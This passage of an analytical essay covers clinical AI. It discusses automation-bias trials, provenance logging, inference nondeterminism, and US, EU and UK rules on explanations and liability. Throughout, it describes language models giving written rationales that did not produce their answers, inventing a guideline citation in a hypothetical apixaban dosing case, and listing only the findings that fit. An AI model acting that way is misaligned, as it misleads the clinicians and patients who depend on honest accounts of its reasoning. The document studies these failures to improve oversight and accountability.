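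Training does not prevent the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after completing 20 hours of training on AI. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73.3% and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points.

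The physicians were free to ignore the recommendations, but about 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but it had no group without a model, so it can't show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice.

Doctors can also agree with a wrong suggestion because they made the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this by running an AI diagnostic assistant in every consultation but hiding its suggestions in some. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 62.3% of consultations when the suggestions were hidden and 74.6% when they were shown.

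When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they could not. Much of the agreement would therefore have happened without seeing the suggestion. The 17-point difference suggests over-reliance but was not statistically significant. The doctors were highly satisfied with the assistant, which came from a company that employed one of the researchers.

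A warning can help physicians without explaining the model's reasoning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour based on the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the ratings, and the ratings would be less useful if all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT-5.1.

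This is evidence against a strict reading of premise 2, since the physicians made better use of the advice without learning what had produced it. Premise 2 is more plausible for outputs that nobody can check independently in time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Explanations may therefore be both most needed and most likely to mislead when outputs are hard to verify.

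### How reasoning that had no effect can still help

Written reasoning that had no effect on the answer can still remind a reader of a finding or an alternative diagnosis they had overlooked. The reader may also spot a false statement in the reasoning and decide to check the answer, as could have happened in Xu's case.

Such a warning is useful only if false statements are more common when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives wrong answers 10% of the time, and that its reasoning contains a false statement in 90% of those cases but in only 20% of the cases where the answer is right. If a reader finds a false statement, the probability that the answer is wrong is

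$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.33$$

If a careful reader finds no false statement, the probability that the answer is wrong falls to about 1.4%. This calculation holds even if a false statement did not cause the wrong answer. In the radiology trial, every wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning came with a faulty explanation. Some correct diagnoses did too, so a false statement is a reason to check the diagnosis but does not prove it wrong.

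The benefit disappears if the model writes equally sound reasons for right and wrong answers. If false statements appeared in the reasons for 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, finding one would leave the probability of a wrong answer at 10%. Training a model to write more convincing reasons could remove the benefit in this way unless it also made the answers more accurate. Readers would then lose a warning sign and might trust the model more.

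A model's reasoning can also mislead when every statement in it is true. A model that follows a colleague's mistaken diagnosis can list the findings that fit and omit those that don't. A reader who checks each statement will find no error and may spend less time looking for what is missing. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about confident errors of this sort. A consultant surgeon said that junior doctors' mistakes are usually detectable, partly because they sound uncertain, but that a junior doctor might not feel able to question a model's confident answer.

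Physicians may also draw the wrong conclusion about later patients from a model's explanation. Suppose a model cites all three criteria for reducing the apixaban dose but actually lowers it for everyone over 80. Its explanation may be good enough to confirm one prescription, but it gives the physician a false reason to stop checking later ones.

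## What a clinical record would have to keep

A physician can often prescribe safely without knowing how a model reached its recommendation, but someone investigating after a patient has been harmed needs to know much more and has only the records the hospital and the vendor kept.

### An investigator's questions

In Xu's apixaban case, an investigator would start with these questions:

| Question | What the hospital would have to keep |
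| --- | --- |
| What did the model see? | The exact input: system instructions, question, record entries and retrieved passages, with their versions |
| Which model was it? | Model version, software version and sampling settings |
| What did it produce? | The raw output, and any calls to tools such as calculators, with the results |
| What did the clinician see and change? | Warnings shown, edits, sign-off and the time of each |
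| What reached the patient? | The final order, and the pharmacy and administration records |

System instructions are text that a developer adds to every request, for example telling the model to cite a guideline.

The log has to keep the exact input because the patient's record can change. Suppose an 82-year-old weighs 75 kg and the laboratory reports a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL at 9:00. At 10:00 the model recommends 5 mg of apixaban, which is correct because the patient meets only one criterion for a reduced dose. At 11:00 the laboratory corrects the creatinine to 1.7. Anyone who opens the record the next day will see two criteria met and a dose that looks wrong, and will probably blame the model. Software may also shorten a long record before sending it to the model, in which case the log has to contain the shortened text.

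The record would have to keep the model's raw output, because a signed note combines the model's words with the clinician's. If a model had recommended 2.5 mg and the physician had changed it to 5 mg, the final order would look the same as in Xu's case. The raw output also shows whether the dose came before or after the rationale.

### Why rerunning the model is no substitute

If the record keeps only the input, running the model again may not reproduce the output, because most systems choose tokens partly at random. Suppose a model gives 5 mg in 10% of runs for this patient. An investigator who repeated the request 20 times would have a 12% chance of never seeing 5 mg, and might then conclude that the physician had misread the screen.

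Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice, but outputs can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by an AI company in September 2025, traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. With three digits, for example:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 \qquad 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101$$

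On the left, each 0.4 disappears when the computer rounds 100.4 to 100. On the right, the two small numbers first add up to 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects how the software divides up long sums, and so the order in which it adds the numbers. A different order can change the rounding slightly. This usually doesn't change the output, but it can decide between two tokens with almost equal scores, and the text may continue differently from there. A recommendation for one patient can therefore depend on how many other people are using the system at that moment, though not on what they ask.

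To see how often this happens, the researchers sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, and most variation in a clinical note would probably be just as harmless. A dose would be at risk of changing only if the model gave two doses nearly equal probability.

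The researchers then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after the new code was improved. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a version built into SGLang, a program for running models. This version also lets users set a seed, a number that determines the random choices, so that outputs are repeatable at higher temperatures too.

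A hospital that runs its own model could therefore get repeatable outputs at a moderate cost, but it would have to keep the same software and type of processor, because changing either can alter the results. Storing old models is cheap if they are open. At two bytes per parameter, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma takes up about 8 gigabytes.

A hospital that uses a commercial model depends on the vendor to be able to rerun it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post by the software company Morph, warns that providers change their models and server settings without notice. Some providers return a code with each answer that should change when the system does. A hospital that logs this code could detect a change but could not restore the old system. The vendor may also have retired the model by the time a lawsuit begins, and then no one outside the company could rerun it.

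Rerunning a model is still useful for experiments, such as estimating how often it makes an error or testing what causes the error. Those experiments also require the exact input, which is another reason to log it.

### What "used" means in a provenance record

Standards for recording where data came from are older than generative AI. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards organisation W3C, uses three basic concepts. An entity is a thing, such as a laboratory result or a draft note. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

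PROV also distinguishes use from derivation. In its example, an artist mixes some paint while making a picture but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. The standard does not specify how to establish a derivation. If a log lists a guideline passage as "used", the passage was in the model's input, but showing that the dose derived from it requires an experiment, such as rerunning the model without the passage.

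Health care has its own version of this scheme in FHIR, a format that record systems use to exchange data. FHIR divides a record into units called resources, such as a laboratory result or a medication order. *Resource Provenance*, from HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, describes a resource that records what a single activity used and produced, when it happened, and who or what was responsible. A separate resource, AuditEvent, logs events as they occur, including searches and reads.

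A provenance record can point to a particular version of a laboratory result, as the creatinine example requires, but only if the software records the version. A link may also point to something the reader cannot open. For example, a record might correctly identify version 7 of a guideline that the hospital has since deleted.

### Marking AI-produced data

HL7's draft guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* sets out how to apply these resources to AI. It requires software to label every resource that AI has influenced with the code AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". Developers can also label single elements, such as the conclusion of a diagnostic report. The guide allows, but does not require, a fuller provenance record that can identify the model, the prompt, the patient data supplied and the human reviewer.

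This choice limits what a hospital can do when a model turns out to be faulty. With provenance records, it can search for everything the model produced and review the affected patients. With labels alone, it can find every AI-influenced resource but not which model was involved, as HL7 acknowledges. A hospital that wants to recall a model's outputs therefore has to require provenance records itself, even though they are optional.

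The label is also only as reliable as the software that applies it. HL7 describes it as a declaration by the system that produced the data, and the guide provides no way to detect undeclared AI use. The guide does not yet cover HL7's older formats.

In one scenario in HL7's guide, an AI system analyses new laboratory results before an appointment. The clinician discusses the analysis with the patient, but the record keeps only the final report. If the analysis contained a false statement that affected the discussion, an investigator would find no copy of it in the patient's record.

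The scenario's provenance record also lists only the information that the AI "determined was relevant and used", while the audit trail records the wider search. But a model's account of what it used may be wrong, just as its written reasoning may be. Listing everything in the input would be safer because no one would have to trust that account.

An earlier version of HL7's guide suggested ways to record tool calls and automated checks, but warned that such detail is very verbose and may not be justified after a model's initial use. That seems reasonable for routine notes, but an error can first appear years after installation, perhaps following an update.

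### The apixaban case as a record

The sample below divides Xu's case into two provenance records, because FHIR uses one for each activity. The times, versions and retrieved passage are invented.

| | The model generates a recommendation | The physician approves an order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Produced | Recommendation, version 1, in full | Apixaban 5 mg twice daily |
| Time | 10:42:07 | 10:42:51 |
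| Responsible | Dosing assistant 3.2, model build of 2 May | Cardiologist |
| Used | Age 82, weight 58 kg, creatinine 1.7 mg/dL, diagnosis; passage on the usual apixaban dose from the hospital guideline, version 7; system instructions; question | Recommendation, version 1 |
| Label | AIAST | AIAST |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 4127 | Not applicable |
| Screen | Not applicable | No warnings, no edits |

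FHIR's Provenance resource has no dedicated fields for the last two rows, so a hospital would need to add its own fields or keep that information in a separate log.

The record shows that the model received the correct values, so missing data did not cause the error. The guideline wording it cited does not appear in the retrieved passage, so the model either invented it or had learned it in training. The physician approved the order 44 seconds later without changing it. The record does not show whether the physician read the rationale in that time, or whether the lower dose would have prevented the bleed.

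The record also doesn't show why the model chose 5 mg. The retrieved passage is an obvious candidate because it gives the usual dose and omits the criteria for the lower one. If the same model is still available, an investigator can run the logged input 100 times with the passage and 100 times without it. Suppose 5 mg appears 90 times with the passage and 10 times without it. At most 10 of those 90 runs would have given 5 mg anyway, so the passage made the difference in roughly eight-ninths of them. That would be good evidence about the cause of the patient's dose, and an investigator couldn't get it from a log that recorded only the model's name.

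### Fields for generated and reconstructed images

Medical images have their own format, DICOM, which stores information about an image alongside its pixels. DICOM (2024) has fields that describe how software derived one image from another and that list the source images. A hospital could use these fields to record that a model converted an MRI scan into a CT scan.

Another field marks synthetic data. DICOM's *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2023) proposed it so that people would not confuse real scans with artificial ones that may look the same. The proposal distinguishes data generated by an algorithm from images reconstructed from a scanner's measurements. Innolitics' searchable copy of the standard lists the field as optional and defines it as showing whether some or all of the content "was made artificially rather than being a faithful representation of acquired data".

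It is unclear how a yes-or-no field should be set for a fast MRI scan in which a model has filled in missing measurements. The image comes from a scanner, which suggests "no", but part of its content comes from what the model learned about other patients, which suggests "yes". The field cannot record this mixture. Repeating the data-consistency check described earlier would also require the scanner's original measurements, which the field does not contain.

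The fields for reconstruction are also fairly coarse. For CT, DICOM (2026) lists two terms for the reconstruction algorithm, filtered back projection and iterative, and no separate term for a neural network. Even some established processing had no field, so DICOM's *Add metal artifact reduction metadata in CT* (2026) proposed a way to record whether software had reduced the streaks that metal implants cause, and which algorithm it used.

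### Xu's audit trails

Xu proposes a more complete log, called a Clinical Algorithmic Audit Trail, for every clinically important use of a language model. It would record the versions of the model and its document collection, the retrieved sources, the prompt and exact output, a measure of the model's uncertainty, and what the clinician did, including how long the review took. The hospital would hold the log, and the developer would have limited access for safety monitoring.

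The design relies on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing the data almost certainly changes the code, and working backwards from the code to the data is normally impractical. One way to make a log tamper-evident is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

$$h_i = H(r_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is entry $i$, $h_i$ is its hash and $H$ is the hash function. If someone alters entry 50, its hash and all the later ones no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them, so someone else has to hold a copy of a recent hash. The method also cannot detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it.

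Xu would also store patient data in the prompt as hashes or substitute codes where feasible, to protect privacy. This conflicts with the need to recover what the model was given. A hash can only confirm a suspected input, and one extra space in a long prompt would prevent a match. For short values, a plain hash offers little privacy. If creatinine results range from 0.1 to 20.0 in steps of 0.1, there are only 200 possibilities, and a program can try them all almost instantly. Hashing with a secret key would prevent outsiders from doing this.

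Xu would let authorised people reconstruct the exact text when necessary. That works only if the hospital has kept either every version of the relevant record entries or an encrypted copy of the prompt. An encrypted copy seems simpler, and an investigator could use it to rerun the model.

Records of clinicians' actions could be useful in aggregate. Xu provisionally suggests that if clinicians accept more than 95% of a system's recommendations, someone should examine whether their review has become a formality. But a high acceptance rate is ambiguous, because clinicians should accept nearly all the recommendations of a very accurate system. Knowing how often they accept incorrect recommendations would help resolve the ambiguity.

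For children, Xu would log the values that determine doses, such as current weight and kidney maturity. In one hypothetical case, a model recommends several times the proper dose of the antibiotic gentamicin for a 7 kg infant. If the log included the infant's weight, an investigator could tell whether the model had misread it or made up a dosing rule.

Nobody has tested the full design in hospitals, and Xu presents it as a proposal that needs pilot studies. With closed commercial models, Xu describes a second-best solution in which the hospital could record only what it sends and receives, and would depend on the developer for the rest.

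### Storage, privacy and secrecy

Xu expects continuous logging to impose significant infrastructure costs but gives no figures. The text itself needs little storage. An input of 60,000 tokens takes up roughly 240 kilobytes, so a million such requests a year would need about 240 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Uncertainty data can take up much more space. Storing the probability of all 262,000 tokens in MedGemma's vocabulary at each step of a 400-token note would take about 210 megabytes, nearly 900 times as much as the input. Keeping only the ten most likely tokens at each step would avoid this and would still show whether another dose had been almost as likely. Most of the expense would probably come from securing the log and connecting it to different record systems.

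Privacy is a harder problem, because a log of exact inputs is a second copy of much of the patient's record. Xu recommends sending the model only the fields it needs, which would reduce the copying but might also leave out a detail that would have prevented an error. Xu also proposes keeping the log as long as other medical records, which means 7 to 30 years depending on the country and the patient's age. A newborn's log would have to be kept at least until adulthood, plus the time allowed for bringing a lawsuit.

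Recordings of visits are especially sensitive because they contain the voices of patients and relatives, and remarks that nobody would put in a medical record. Yet only the recording can prove that the software misheard a dose. A recording of a 15-minute visit takes up about 4 megabytes at a typical quality for speech, so storage is not the main reason to delete it. A hospital could keep recordings for a fixed period, such as 90 days, but it would lose the evidence for any harm discovered later.

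Logs can also become evidence in court. Xu would let each side obtain them under the existing rules for exchanging documents, while protecting internal quality reviews as hospitals do now. In the apixaban case, the physician could use the log to prove that the model had cited a non-existent guideline, and the patient's lawyer could use it to show that the review took 44 seconds. Hospitals and vendors may therefore be tempted to keep less in the logs, and particularly to leave out drafts that a clinician corrected.

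A vendor may treat its system instructions as confidential, and some vendors show only a summary of the model's written reasoning. The hospital's log would then lack the text an investigator might most want to see. An independent expert could examine the full text under a confidentiality agreement, if the vendor had kept it.

### AI text in later notes

An error in one note can spread to later ones. Suppose the model's statement that the patient "does not meet the criteria for a lower dose" goes into a signed clinic note. A month later, another physician copies the sentence into a referral letter, and a second model includes it in a hospital summary. The record now contains the statement three times, apparently from three sources. A program that checks claims against the record would find support for it, although all three copies come from one sentence the model invented.

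Provenance records could expose this if each document pointed to the version it came from. The investigator could then follow the links from the summary back to the letter, the clinic note, and the original output. But the links break if the physician copies the sentence by hand and the software treats it as new text. The AIAST label could disappear in the same way. For images, DICOM has an explicit rule that anything derived from data with the synthetic flag should also carry the flag.

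HL7 suggests using the label to exclude AI-influenced data when training new models, because training mainly on generated text can degrade them. A system that recommends drugs might also exclude such data. Excluding every labelled note could become impractical as more notes carry the label. Most US hospitals have software that drafts visit notes, so the excluded notes could include the most recent account of a patient's illness. The label also does not distinguish a note written by a model from one in which a model suggested a single phrase. Labelling individual elements of a note would help, but the guide makes this optional.

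### What two deployed systems keep

Two small German practices with about ten doctors in total already use HL7's draft. Malte Sussdorff, a software engineer, described their system at a meeting in August, according to Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026). It converts speech to text, replaces identifying details, and has a language model suggest entries for the record. A doctor approves each entry before the software saves it with a provenance record. Sussdorff said adding this took about an hour of preparation with an AI agent and a day of implementation.

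The draft gives no guidance on chains of models like this one, so Sussdorff's team saves the transcript separately with its own provenance record. An investigator can then tell whether an error was already in the transcript or first appeared when the language model processed it. The software saves an entry only after a doctor approves it, so rejected suggestions may not be recorded. At the time of the meeting, the system did not apply the AIAST label, but Sussdorff planned to add it, along with an "AI assisted" marker that doctors could click to see the details.

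Chi Mei Medical Center, a larger hospital in Taiwan, is a less complete example. It has used a generative model to support doctors on dialysis rounds since April 2024. Liu and colleagues, who work there, recommend that such a service keep the model and prompt versions, the relevant sources and users' changes. They present these as specifications and do not claim that the hospital has implemented them all.

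## What regulators and courts require

Liu and colleagues' advice on record-keeping is not binding. As of December 2026, US and EU law requires much less than someone investigating Xu's apixaban case would want. US rules mostly cover what developers tell professionals about a system. The EU has passed broader requirements to log events and make outputs interpretable, but they don't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

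### The FDA's condition

US law treats software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device unless an exemption applies. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
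2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as record entries and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, instead of relying primarily on the software.

Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device and may need FDA clearance or approval before sale. Developers can therefore make the software's recommendations reviewable or have it regulated as a device. The second option is closer to what Durán and Jongsma recommend, because it can rely on evidence that the system works.

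Most imaging software fails the first criterion for exemption from device regulation, however well it explains its outputs. A program that drafts findings from a scan is regulated as a device, though one that summarises a radiologist's written findings may be exempt.

A dosing assistant may fail the third criterion, because the FDA does not count a specific treatment directive as a recommendation. However, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy could cover an assistant that recommended an apixaban dose for Xu's patient, because the label supports only one dose for that patient.

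In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because professionals would have too little time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency's examples include sepsis alarms, so the system in Xu's sepsis case would be a device. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Choosing a long-term anticoagulant dose in a clinic probably would not count. In the guidance, the FDA considers the time the intended user is expected to have, which may be more than a physician in a crowded clinic actually has.

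### Two readings of "basis"

The statute does not define "basis". Xu argues that language models fail the fourth criterion in three ways. First, the real basis of an output is its token probabilities, which no clinician can review. Second, the model may invent citations or cite sources that do not support its claims. Third, a single confident recommendation hides the model's uncertainty.

The opposing reading is that the basis means the evidence and logic that the software offers for review, not the computation. A physician who has the patient's values and the apixaban label can judge the dose without knowing what happened inside the model. This reading fits most of the guidance. The FDA asks for a plain-language summary of the general approach (such as "AI/ML techniques") and descriptions of the data and validation studies, but not for parameters or a trace of the computation. It also advises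 developers to avoid overloading the reader.

One of the FDA's examples also counts against Xu's first argument. In it, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The algorithm fails the fourth criterion because its developer has not adequately disclosed the inputs, the details of the datasets, or the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". These omissions would hardly matter if no trained model could meet this criterion.

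But the phrase "key variables that influenced" refers to causes. The agency also says that professionals benefit from understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient", for example by matching the patient's data to guideline criteria. A language model can write such a match without having used it to reach the recommendation. A developer who presents the match as the logic that produced the dose is claiming that the explanation is faithful, and the experiments on written reasoning give good reason to test that claim. The FDA does not say how developers should establish which variables influenced a recommendation.

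The two readings would treat three versions of the apixaban output differently:

| Output | Basis means the computation | Basis means evidence and logic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 mg, with invented guideline wording | Fails | Fails |
| 2.5 mg written by a language model, with the patient's values, the three criteria and a link to the label | Fails | Probably passes |
| 2.5 mg calculated by ordinary software from displayed values and the label's rule | Passes for the dose calculation | Probably passes |

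Xu's second argument therefore succeeds on either reading, because nobody can review a source that does not exist. But the criterion concerns what the software is intended to do, so one invented citation would not necessarily make an otherwise reviewable product a device. The third argument is weaker because the FDA wants the output to identify unknowns such as missing or corrupted data, but does not ask for the model's probabilities.

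The evidence reading seems better, partly because the statute's stated purpose is to stop professionals from relying primarily on the software. A link to the label serves that purpose even if the accompanying rationale is unfaithful. Xu's reading would subject nearly all language models that recommend treatment to device regulation, which may be good policy, but the guidance does not go that far. The guidance is nonbinding, so a court could interpret the statute differently. Covington criticises the guidance for not addressing AI, and it does not settle how the condition applies to generated explanations.

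### Other American disclosure rules

The federal HTI-1 rule covers more general information. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified health record software to give users "source attributes" for the decision-support tools they supply. Predictive tools have 31 attributes, including the intended use, the training data and the validation results. The rule defines predictive tools broadly enough to include many generative models. But a developer need not supply the attributes of another company's tool, so a hospital that adds one, such as a dosing assistant, may have to get this information by contract.

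Source attributes describe a model in general and don't explain why it produced a particular patient's dose. They could still show that nobody had tested the model on patients with poor kidney function. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the source-attribute requirements as part of a wider reduction in the rules for certified software.

Some states require clinicians to tell patients about certain uses of AI. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when generative AI writes a message about a patient's clinical information. The message must disclose this and explain how to contact a human. Messages that a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed are exempt, so many AI-drafted portal messages can go out without a notice. In Texas, SB 1188 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations to tell patients and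 to review the records the AI creates. Neither law entitles a patient to know why the model produced a particular statement.

### Logs and interpretable outputs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk under Annex I if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Annex III lists other high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Most high-risk clinical tools fall under Annex I, although Xu places medical AI under Annex III. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, correctly lists medical devices under Annex I. Xu's dosing assistant would probably be high-risk under Annex I, because EU device law requires outside assessment of most software that informs treatment decisions.

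The distinction affects both when the duties apply and what rights patients have. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date stayed at 2 August 2026. In the table, the provider is usually the developer and the deployer is the hospital.

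| Article | What it requires | Who must do it | Applies to medical devices from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | The system can record events automatically | Provider | August 2028 |
| 13 | Deployers can interpret outputs and use them appropriately | Provider | August 2028 |
| 14 | People can oversee the system and override its outputs | Provider | August 2028 |
| 19 | Keep logs under the provider's control for at least six months | Provider | August 2028 |
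| 26 | Assign competent overseers, monitor use, and keep logs under the deployer's control for at least six months | Deployer | August 2028 |
| 86 | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected | Deployer | Only if the use is also in Annex III |

The logging duty is broad but vague. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the product after sale and monitoring its operation. It sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, which must record the input data that led to a match. It sets none for a dosing assistant, so a provider could argue that a log without the full prompt or retrieved passages is enough. Without those, an investigator might be unable to rerun the case.

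The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for medicine, where a patient may sue years later. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws can change it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, which reproduces the text for providers. A hospital could reasonably conclude that it should keep logs of outputs that affect treatment for as long as the medical record.

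Article 13 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires enough transparency for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A physician might be able to do this with the model's known error rates, the patient's values and a link to the label, or might need to know what caused the output. The wording does not clearly require a causal account of each output, which leaves a question much like the one about "basis". Article 14 adds that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias.

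Two parts of the European Union's 2026 amendment could reduce these duties further. The Commission can limit several of them, including those in Articles 12, 13, 14 and 19, if product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify how. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are also exempt until their design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a system in 2029 without the logging that the AI Act otherwise requires, if that system first went on sale in July 2028 and its design has not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption may matter less for language models because developers update them often, though not every update will be a significant design change.

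Software that only transcribes a visit and drafts a note may not be a medical device, in which case it would usually fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Separately, Article 50 of the Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images and audio in a machine-readable way, with some exceptions for assistive editing. For systems on the market before August 2026, the deadline was 2 December 2026. The mark can show that a model produced the content, but not how the model produced it.

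### A patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. The European Commission's *Article 86* limits this right to systems listed in Annex III, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reads it the same way. The right does not cover a dosing assistant that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so it would not help Xu's patient.

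Annex III covers some health uses, including triage of emergency patients, pricing of health insurance and decisions on eligibility for public healthcare. A triage tool can be both a medical device and an Annex III system, in which case the patients it assesses could use Article 86. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists a decision about them, but this duty does not cover medical devices outside Annex III.

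The starting date is not entirely clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026. The amendment did not postpone the article, but it postponed until December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. A patient could argue that the list in Annex III is enough for the right to apply now, while a hospital could argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet.

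The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may give patients a stronger right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that significantly affect them. Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough if the person could not understand it.

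"Actually applied" is close to a requirement of faithfulness. A medically sound rationale that had nothing to do with the result would not meet it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. An investigator can test such an explanation by rerunning the model. For a model that follows the apixaban label, the correct explanation would be that changing any one of this patient's three values leaves the dose at 2.5 mg, but changing two raises it to 5 mg. If the model in Xu's case gives everyone 5 mg, the truthful explanation would be that changing the values does not affect the dose, which would make the error obvious.

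Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. A company that claims the information is secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The main obstacle for Xu's patient is that this right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and a physician approved the order. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. A patient could argue that a physician who approves nearly everything draws as strongly on the model. Courts would have to decide how much review is enough, and a log of edits and review times would be useful evidence. Patients can also request a copy of their personal data without showing that the decision was automated. The copy should normally include the values and recommendation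 in a stored prompt and output, but the request does not require the hospital to explain them.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, oversees software that qualifies as a medical device. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance, note software that uses generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to qualify. UK data protection law gives people safeguards, including human intervention, against significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Those rules therefore usually wouldn't apply to a prescription that a physician had genuinely reviewed. British courts may consider the C-203/22 ruling but don't have to follow it.

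### Missing logs and liability

Xu says that under current American doctrine the physician in the apixaban case would bear primary liability for failing to check the citation. The learned intermediary doctrine may protect the developer. Under that doctrine, a manufacturer's duty is to warn the physician, who is supposed to judge the risks for the patient. Xu argues that this makes little sense when the developer is better placed than the physician to detect invented evidence.

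Xu proposes that some liability should shift to the developer if an output is dangerously wrong, contains deceptive support such as an invented citation, and cannot feasibly be verified by a competent clinician in normal work. The apixaban output clearly meets the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful because the physician, though busy, could have checked the label's three criteria quickly. The test would fit better if the model had misread a scan that nobody could readily reassess.

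In the EU, manufacturers face greater legal risk from missing evidence under the revised Product Liability Directive. The directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient does not have to prove negligence, but must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link. Once the patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets.

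The effect of a missing log depends on why it is missing:

- If the vendor has the log and refuses a disclosure order, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- If the product could not keep a log that safety law required, the court can presume a defect for that reason. The directive's introductory text gives this example. The AI Act will not supply such a requirement for medical devices until August 2028.
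- If the vendor lawfully deleted the log or never had it, there is no automatic presumption. The court can still presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. National law still governs negligence claims against the hospital or physician. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, but listed it for withdrawal in 2025.

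Xu's patient could win without explaining the model's internal computation. If the raw output survives, it shows the dose the software recommended, and the label shows that this was twice the proper dose. The patient would then need medical evidence linking the dose to the bleed. If only the final order survives, the vendor can suggest that the model recommended 2.5 mg and the physician changed it.

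Keeping too few records can also hurt a vendor's defense. Suppose the hospital had added an outdated guideline to the system, and that guideline caused the wrong dose. A log of the retrieved passage would help the vendor rebut a presumption of defect, or argue that the hospital had modified the product and should share responsibility. Without the log, the vendor might be unable to prove that the guideline caused the error.
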